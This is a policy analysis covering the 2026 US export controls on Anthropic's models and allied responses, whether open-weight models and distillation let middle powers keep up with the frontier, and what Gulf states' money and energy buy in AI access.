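Officials were more worried. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China or Russia might use the models, according to a copy of the letter described in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Freifeld and Shepardson). *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that a White House official told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

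Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Freifeld and Shepardson that the department had never used this power before. He issued an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The department often uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Its legal basis is also doubtful because customers use the models remotely, and specialists pointed out that the export regulations do not control remote access.

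The procedure is probably more worrying for allies than the legal theory. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to approve letters of this kind. Lutnick could therefore send the letter without the agreement of anyone responsible for America's alliances.

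Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes this more mildly, as a government request, and says the company shared a list of participants with officials. It adds that such a process should not become the long-term default.

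Americans regained access to Anthropic's models first. On 26 June the US government let the company offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. ENISA began testing it only in September, when The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that a newer version was already out.

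### How allied governments reacted

British officials spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models.

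European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded politely to the US export controls on Anthropic, saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Canada's Mark Carney didn't blame anyone, but thought it would be wrong not to diversify afterwards (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026). Emmanuel Macron went further and warned that France would not buy models that someone else could switch off overnight, while India's Narendra Modi asked for "broad and inclusive" access (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026).

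At the G7 summit in mid-June, leaders discussed restoring access for a limited number of "trusted partners", according to diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). They were still discussing the scheme when the summit ended. The EU then took up the matter with the White House, because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, asked for something closer to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. He argues in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) that trusted partners should help design the controls, so that all of them apply similar standards.

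### Unreliable, or wrong and quickly corrected?

There is a good case that the cut-off was a mistake that Washington soon corrected. It affected Americans too, and Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. AI Frontiers judged at the time that Europe had lost little, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their essential services. It also thought it plausible that officials had wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were the tool available.

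The decision of 26 June is stronger evidence of unreliability than Britain's earlier failure to get an exemption. Anthropic could not distinguish British users from Russian ones, so permission to serve British users would not have helped until it could. By 26 June, the US government was approving organisations by name and could easily have included a British hospital or a German bank, but it approved only American organisations.

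Nineteen days is also a long time for a service that others depend on to be unavailable. Cloud companies commonly promise 99.9% availability, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Fable 5 was off for about 5% of a year in one stretch. Today an ally can cope by switching to another model. Switching would be much harder in the Chokepoint World that Winter-Levy and colleagues describe, where the best models are far ahead of the rest and allies might have to lobby for access even for their government agencies.

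Washington has reversed the cut-off but kept the power to impose another. Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he reserved the right to reimpose the controls. None of the conditions Anthropic accepted gives allies notice or a hearing. Kessler told Congress to expect more rules on frontier models, but also said that companies now knew the government had tools to limit the models' distribution.

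The Financial Times reported that in September Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute to test before release, although comparable American organisations had it. British officials suspected a wider turn towards protectionism. It is hard to tell whether they were right, because Anthropic has not explained its decision and the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier.

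On balance, the episode looks more like Skybolt than the McMahon Act, because Washington acted for its own reasons and repaired most of the damage within weeks. It shows that allies have no special claim on American models when officials in Washington are alarmed, as they would be during a serious cyberattack, but not that the United States would abandon an ally under attack. Access to American models is reliable enough for ordinary office work but not for a power grid or an air force, at least until allies have a written exemption and the company has a way to apply it.

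### What changed afterwards

Politicians cited the order as a reason for many plans that were already under way.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Link to the order |
|---|---|---|
| EU Tech Sovereignty Package | 3 June | None, as it came first |
| Canada's national AI strategy | Early June | None, as it came first |
| Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund | Already set up by June | None, though the order strengthened the case for it |
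| EU talks with Washington on access to Anthropic's models | June | Direct |
| EU signature of Pax Silica | Late June | Unclear |
| Franco-German agreement on AI and other technologies | July | Possible |

The talks between Brussels and Washington are the clearest consequence of the cut-off. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes them as a direct response, and the EU then sent a delegation to plan a wider dialogue that would include frontier models. The Franco-German agreement, reported in *Germany and France strengthen technology alliance* (2026), probably had other causes as well, because it also covers space, fusion and quantum technology.

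New spending is much harder to trace to the order. The EU package described by DigiconAsia covers chips, cloud services, open-source software and energy, but the Commission drafted it before the order was issued. The order may still help it pass. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* argues that Lutnick's directive reinforced a European view of the United States as unreliable. If the budget grew between the draft and the final vote, and legislators cited the June order as the reason, that would be better evidence of a link than any of the speeches.

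However, the EU signed on to the American-led Pax Silica while Washington was still withholding the models. Officials had probably planned this well before June, but it also fits Snyder's theory, in which an ally that fears abandonment and has nowhere else to go often moves closer to its protector. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

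## Whether followers can keep up by copying and using open models

A government that wants an alternative to American models can train its own model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or download an open-weight model and adapt it. Both methods cost far less than frontier development but leave the follower some months behind. Whether that is close enough depends on how fast the leader advances and whether American companies and Chinese developers keep allowing both methods.

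### How distillation works

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it does this for tokens, which can be parts of words.) In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. Training reduces a number called the loss, which in its basic form is

L = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for word *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. Suppose the teacher continues "The bridge is made of" with "steel" 60% of the time, "stone" 30% and "wood" 10%, while the student's figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. The loss is 1.18. It would fall to 0.90, the lowest possible value, if the student matched the teacher exactly.

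Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all its probabilities, so students usually learn from the model's written answers. The formula still works if *p* is 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for every other word. But the student learns less from each word, because the written answer doesn't show that "stone" was also a good answer.

Copying a model's reasoning takes less compute than discovering it because the original developer has already done the search. A model that learns to reason by trial and error has to attempt each problem many times, and many of the attempts teach it little. A model trained to copy another gets a worked solution, with a correction at every word.

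In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much smaller models gain by copying a stronger one. It used its reasoning model R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of them worked reasoning, and trained six smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on them. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same Qwen model reached only 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead of on R1's examples. A model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for a good home computer, solved 55.5% after training on the examples. DeepSeek cautioned that surpassing the model being copied would probably still take stronger base models and more trial-and-error training.

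Open models have since become much more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models from 2026, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that in July, Kimi K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see.

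### Adapting an open model

A state that has downloaded an open-weight model can train it further on local text and on examples of good answers in its own languages, then run it on its own machines. This keeps data in the country, and no foreign company can switch the model off.

The extra training can be very cheap. A common method called LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A layer with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million parameters. LoRA might add two tables of 4,096 by 16, with about 131,000 parameters in total, or 0.8% as many.

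| Model | Foreign base | What the developers added |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4, Singapore (November 2025 version) | Alibaba's Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | More than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text |
| Sahabat-AI, Indonesia (2024) | Google's Gemma 2, through an earlier SEA-LION | About 450,000 Indonesian examples and nearly 200,000 in Javanese and Sundanese |
| K2 Think, United Arab Emirates (2025) | Alibaba's Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Worked reasoning, then trial-and-error training |

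Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and Singapore added roughly 0.3% as many to make SEA-LION. That was enough to put SEA-LION first among open models of moderate size on a test of Southeast Asian languages, though the programme that built it had also helped design the test. K2 Think's developers reported a score of 90.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Researchers at ETH Zurich then found that some problems from other tests used to evaluate the model had appeared in its training data, and that it scored below similar models in fairer comparisons.

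The Singaporean and Emirati developers have moved in opposite directions. Singapore trained its first models from scratch in 2023, then switched to building on American models and later a Chinese one. The Emirati team started from Alibaba's Qwen and moved to its own base model in 2026. Singapore gets a stronger model for its money, but depends on Alibaba or someone else to publish the next one. South Korea considered that dependence serious enough to eliminate the internet company Naver from its national competition in January 2026 for using an image-reading component from Qwen.

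### How far behind are open models?

In the most recent measurement, the best open model was about three months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) defines an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. A closed model had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 at its launch. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

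Epoch AI gets a slightly larger figure by averaging over time. It compared the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with current and past frontier models, and found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its own index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The four-month figure uses a generous test that counts an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the data. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the lag rises to six months.

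The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The model looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which includes unpublished tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
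| Fixing software bugs, public test | 74% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, private test | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly private test | 46% | 79% |
| Breaking into software, CAISI's own test | 32% | 71% |

CAISI combines such results into one ability score, where a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which multiplies the odds by about 12. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 92% of the time.

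Developers of open models may train harder for public tests, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly and make the gap look larger. If Raschka's index understates the gap by the full estimated amount, the lag would be about six months rather than 93 days.

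In cybersecurity, the lag is a little longer than the general indexes suggest. In October, Barry found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten in its earlier tests.

All things considered, three months is optimistic for the best open model today and six is a fair working figure.

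### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

A lag in months does not show how much more the leader can do. One way to estimate that is to compare effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* a year and the follower is *m* months behind, the leader has *g*^(*m*/12) times as much effective compute as the follower.

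| Growth in a year | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Hundredfold | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |

Tenfold annual growth in effective compute is close to the recent rate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the world's additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 7.5 times. Hundredfold annual growth would probably require AI to speed up AI research. If growth rose from tenfold to hundredfold a year, a follower that stayed six months behind would see the leader's advantage rise from about 3 times to 10 times. The follower would have to halve its lag to three months to keep that advantage at about 3 times.

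Even if effective compute grows at a steady tenfold a year, the follower's absolute shortfall increases. If the leader has 100 units today and the follower has 32, a year later they will have 1,000 and 316, and the shortfall will have risen from 68 units to 684. How much this matters depends on whether the useful work a country gets from AI rises in proportion to effective compute, which nobody has established.

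Raschka's figures may show the start of such a change. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, and Kimi scored 337. The frontier took 84 days to gain those 14 points, then gained another 31 in the next 93 days. But a few large releases can make any short period look fast.

Copying a model also doesn't provide the chips to run it. If the United States and China had the same model, the United States could still run about seven times as many copies as China, based on Bogaart and colleagues' figures for AI compute delivered since 2022.

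### What could close the routes

American companies are trying to stop rivals from distilling their models by watching for suspicious use, closing accounts and showing less of a model's reasoning. The dispute is about permission, since distillation is a standard technique. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own larger one. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint congressional report which found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Beijing rejects such accusations and says the United States wants an AI monopoly, according to ABC News' *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

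The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites the cybersecurity results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as some support for this. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Distillation can copy only what the original model will write, and the public versions of American models refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks. But a model could have the same weakness because its developer had fewer chips or concentrated on public coding tests.

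Z.AI's delay after the companies tightened their defences is better evidence that distillation mattered. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because of those defences, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime, so the defences have slowed Z.AI but not stopped it.

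A company can also keep its best model to itself, so that outsiders cannot learn from it and public rankings do not include it. If American labs waited three months before releasing each new model, a follower three months behind the best public models would be six months behind the best unreleased ones.

The third obstacle is a US rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies could not import Nvidia's best processors but could rent them in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026), the export control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using such rentals to get around existing restrictions.

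According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know a data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 chips of the same class as the H100.

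The rule also applies directly to middle powers. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences for advanced chips, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. But the rule also removes one legal obstacle to sharing models by abolishing an unenforced control on exporting their weights.

Moonshot expects to put out major releases a year or more apart, instead of every six months, if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' sources. Suppose each release is two months behind the frontier when it appears. With a release every six months, users are five months behind on average (two, plus half of six). With one a year, they are eight months behind on average, even though each new model is still only two months behind at release. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models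 may slip by up to nine months. Other countries that build on those models would fall behind too.

Finally, Chinese developers could stop publishing weights. The House committee thinks that publication is a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China, and that China has begun charging for it. Epoch AI's data already list some of Alibaba's stronger models, including Qwen3-Max, as available only through Alibaba's own service. A country would keep whatever it had downloaded, but a model three months behind today would be 15 months behind in a year. At tenfold growth a year, the leader's advantage would rise from 1.8 times to about 18 times.

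Ergo, an American model, limits this danger for now. It is about three months behind Kimi, so a country that lost access to new Chinese models could switch to Ergo and have a lag of about six months. The country would then depend on an American company to keep publishing its models.

### Uses that do not need the frontier

The best reply to all this is that most work doesn't need the strongest model. The earlier case for a second-best fallback rested on tasks with a fixed standard, such as processing tax returns, and open models can do a quickly growing number of these. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year. Customers already use open models heavily. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which runs open models for others, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice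 the volume OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March.

For work of this kind, being late costs a fixed amount. If a new use of AI is worth 1% of GDP a year and a country gets it six months after the leader, the country loses half a percent of GDP once and then gets the full benefit. The loss would recur with each new use, but the country would still grow richer. Open models can also be cheaper. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests.

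Williams (2026) argues in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open-weight models. If so, what the Carnegie matrix calls the frontier premium would be small for most buyers, however far ahead frontier models were on difficult tests.

The reply works much less well for security. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. Criminals can download the same model. A government with only open models defends itself with roughly the same tools as its attackers, while organisations with access to Mythos start several months ahead. A country could reasonably use a follower's model for hospital paperwork and still need an American one to protect hospital networks.

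### Measurements that would settle it

Five measurements would show whether following is viable. The thresholds below are judgements, based on the figures above.

| Measurement | Following looks viable if | It looks doubtful if |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best open model on private tests, every quarter | It stays under about six months | It passes nine months and keeps growing |
| Growth of the leader's effective compute | It stays near tenfold a year | It approaches a hundredfold |
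| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | Labs release within weeks | Labs keep their best models for months |
| Open models' success at real local work, in local languages and on local machines | Staff finish nearly as much as with the best closed model | They need the closed model for essential tasks |
| Number of independent developers publishing strong weights | Several, in more than one country | One, or only companies under one government |

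Outside testers can already do the first and count the developers for the last. Only the labs know when they finished a model, so governments would have to require them to disclose the date, at least confidentially. The fourth is the cheapest, and a ministry could start now with a few hundred of its own tasks.

Moonshot's next major model will be an early test of the US restrictions. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and usually releases a major model every six months, so the next would be due in early 2027. If it arrives on time, with published weights and a lag of less than six months on private tests, the restrictions will have done little to close the open-weight route. A delay until summer would suggest that they had more effect, especially if Z.AI's flagship were also late.

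## Whether Gulf money, energy and land buy secure access

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar are trying to buy a place at the AI frontier rather than follow a few months behind. Gulf sovereign wealth funds control roughly $5 trillion, and the region has cheap gas, strong sun, empty land and rulers who can approve a power line without years of hearings. In return, its governments want American chips and models, data centres on their own soil and good standing in Washington. Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than anything else they can offer, because electricity shortages could limit AI even in the United States by 2030.

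### How the UAE chose a side

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the country's main AI company. G42 used to buy equipment from Huawei and own shares in Chinese technology companies. In 2023 Washington began requiring licences to export Nvidia's best chips to the Gulf, partly because it feared they would reach China. That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Within months G42 announced it had sold its Chinese holdings.

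Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024. After consulting the US and UAE governments, the two companies signed a binding agreement to meet US standards for security, export controls and customer checks. Microsoft credits its security work for the chip licences it won under the Biden administration, when few companies had any.

When President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and run it with American companies. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the US at least as large as those in the UAE. Reuters reported preliminary terms that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips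 a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

The licences came six months later, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* approved up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that a gigawatt of computing needs about 500,000 chips. At that rate, G42's 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts (MW), or 1.4% of the planned campus's capacity.

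In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into the group of countries that get the best treatment under US export rules. The other members are NATO countries and other allies, and the UAE is the only member outside the international export control regimes (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The Emirati government, G42, its affiliate Core42 and American companies such as Amazon and OpenAI no longer need licences for AI chips they use in the UAE.

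The campus is only now close to opening. In December 2026 G42's data centre company finished two buildings for the first 200 MW and began testing them ahead of opening, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that the company will soon deliver another 100 MW in Ajman, one of the country's smaller emirates.

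### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, has bigger plans than G42 but has made less progress on them. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that it wants more than 6 GW of computing and is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. Customers are already using its AMD chips, and Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports plans for up to 250 MW more from 2027. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that construction has started on the first part of a campus on the Red Sea. In October Humain was still inviting bids to build a 100 MW centre in Riyadh for about $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

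Humain's expanded partnership with Nvidia would add 14 MW of AI capacity first and 70 MW in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*. Humain would keep only 20 of those 70 MW for its own cloud service, and an unnamed American customer would get the other 50.

Qatar started later. In December 2025 Qai, a new AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, announced a $20 billion joint venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield to build data centres in Qatar and abroad.

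| Project | Announced | Built, spent or ordered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE–US campus | 5 GW | Buildings for 200 MW, not yet in service | Telecompaper |
| Microsoft's spending in the UAE | $15.2 billion from 2023 to 2029 | About $7.3 billion by the end of 2025 | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's chips in the UAE | Licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, an older Nvidia chip | The equivalent of 21,500 A100s by late 2025 | Microsoft |
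| Humain's Red Sea campus | 1.5 GW | First 100 MW under construction | MEED |
| Humain's Nvidia chips | Up to 600,000 in three years, some of them in the United States | About 27,000 planned, the first due in late 2026 | EconoTimes |

### What the host controls

The 2025 agreement reserves computing capacity at the Abu Dhabi campus for the biggest American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. If the preliminary terms survived, G42 gets one chip in five. The rest of the country mostly gets rent, jobs and the chance to buy services from the American tenants.

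According to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), G42 and Core42 have until 10 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies" if they want to keep buying chips without a licence. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* says their approval expires on 6 April unless Washington acts. If the condition means incorporating in the United States, G42, the UAE's national AI champion, would have to put itself under American law to keep that access. The deadline does not apply to Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but their approval does not extend to state-owned companies.

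News reports also made the July rule sound more generous than it was. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens exceptions to the licensing requirements but leaves the requirements in place, and that US officials must approve recipients by name. Those officials can also withdraw approval from individual recipients.

Gulf investment does not guarantee access to models. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the campus's first gigawatt could connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. But the June order against Anthropic's models applied to Emiratis and Qataris too, even though Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, already owned shares in the company.

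### When money and power are scarce

Gulf money is worth most to American companies when they cannot raise enough elsewhere. In 2025 the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Even if all of it went into AI, that $140 billion a year would be only a fifth of what five American companies expect to spend on capital projects in 2026. The actual sum will be far smaller, because *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) also lists energy, manufacturing and minerals among the UAE's investments. The money still matters to AI developers that spend more than they earn, and it would matter much more if other investors became less willing to fund them.

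Electricity is a stronger bargaining asset, though mainly because of how soon it can be supplied. Suppose a gigawatt of AI computing earns $10 billion a year. If a company can open it in Abu Dhabi a year sooner than in Texas, it gains about $10 billion, less running costs. If Emirati electricity is also three cents a kilowatt-hour cheaper, the company saves about $260 million a year. A Gulf government's leverage therefore depends much more on how quickly it can deliver power than on how cheaply.

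The Gulf also doesn't have all the power it needs for AI ready to use. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In November, a Saudi state fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for chips that would use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could serve 1 GW. In *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), Nexithon Technologies interprets these loans as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips.

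If chips stay scarcer than power, Gulf sites lose most of their appeal to Washington, because American sites with spare power could use the chips that go to Abu Dhabi.

### Who would be more exposed after five years?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described what others came to call the obsolescing bargain. Before a foreign company invests in a mine or an oilfield, it has more bargaining power than the host country because it can go elsewhere. Once the company has built the project, it cannot move it, and the host can demand better terms. Saudi Arabia did this to the American owners of the oil company Aramco, taking a 25% stake in 1973 and raising it to 60% in 1974 and 100% by 1980.

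Data centres do not fit this pattern well. An oilfield keeps producing after its foreign owners leave, but a data centre needs new chips every few years. In Abu Dhabi, the host is also putting up the buildings, which will be worth little if American tenants stop renewing their chips.

Seizing the machines could still be tempting. Suppose a new batch of chips arrives each year, does work worth 100 in its first year, loses a third of its value every year after that and leaves service after five. Once five batches are running, they do work worth about 260 a year, and a host entitled to a fifth gets 52. If the host took everything, deliveries would stop, and the ageing chips would do work worth about 160 in the next year, then 94, 49 and 20, for a total of about 323. That is a little over six years of the host's normal share. If the chips did only half their usual work without American software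 and spare parts, the total would equal only about three years of that share.

As host, the UAE would have much more to lose than chips. American companies could lock or delete their models there, as they could in any data centre abroad. Washington could also freeze Emirati investments in the United States, which the Commerce Department values at more than $1 trillion, and reconsider how far it would defend the UAE.

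American companies would lose comparatively little from a seizure. If the campus reached its full 5 GW by 2031 and they used 4 GW of it, out of 100 GW they had worldwide, they would lose 4% of their capacity. By then Emirati ministries, banks and hospitals might depend on American AI. Microsoft reported in late 2025 that 59% of the UAE's population already used generative AI, the highest share in the world.

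The UAE would therefore probably be the more exposed side after five years. That could change if a long American power shortage made the Gulf sites hard to replace, or if Chinese chips became as good as Nvidia's and gave the UAE another supplier. But the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China as one condition of getting American chips, so it would first have to rebuild those ties. Chatham House calls this kind of alignment a bet, and considers that the UAE made it from a strong position and won real concessions.

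### Missiles and investors

Iran has shown that data centres in the Gulf are also vulnerable to attack by third parties. Its attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened the Abu Dhabi campus in a video that included a purported map of its site. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

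Emirati officials then began to rethink the campus, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase will go ahead with extra protection. Officials will probably spread the rest across the country, and are considering air defences, underground buildings and sites inside mountains for military data. Reuters could not establish what this would cost or how long it would delay construction. G42 says the work is progressing as planned.

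So far the attacks seem to have changed the design of these projects more than the willingness to pay for them. The first two Abu Dhabi buildings were finished within the year, and Humain was raising money during the war. But reports like these cover projects that survived and leave out any companies that quietly chose Norway or Texas instead.

The war may even have helped the UAE get chips. The Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by the UAE's "key role" in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* presents the rule as a reward for military help. Saudi Arabia, which has at least as much oil and land, did not get into the same group. Money and energy got both countries their first licences, but they don't seem to have been enough to get the UAE its better treatment.

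### How long oil leverage lasted

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because both countries had supported Israel in that month's war. By January 1974 the official price of a barrel had risen from about $3 to nearly $12. European governments issued a statement closer to the Arab position, but Israel kept most of the land it had taken in 1967. The producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974.

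High prices then encouraged substitutes. Oil companies developed fields in Alaska and the North Sea, power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy, and drivers bought smaller cars. OPEC, the exporters' group that includes the main Gulf producers, produced more than half of the world's oil in 1973 but less than a third in 1985. Saudi Arabia tried to keep the price up by cutting its production from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.4 million in 1985. It then abandoned this policy, and the price roughly halved in 1986.

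The producers' power over prices thus lasted about twelve years, but the security relationship lasted longer. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States sent hundreds of thousands of troops to Saudi Arabia.

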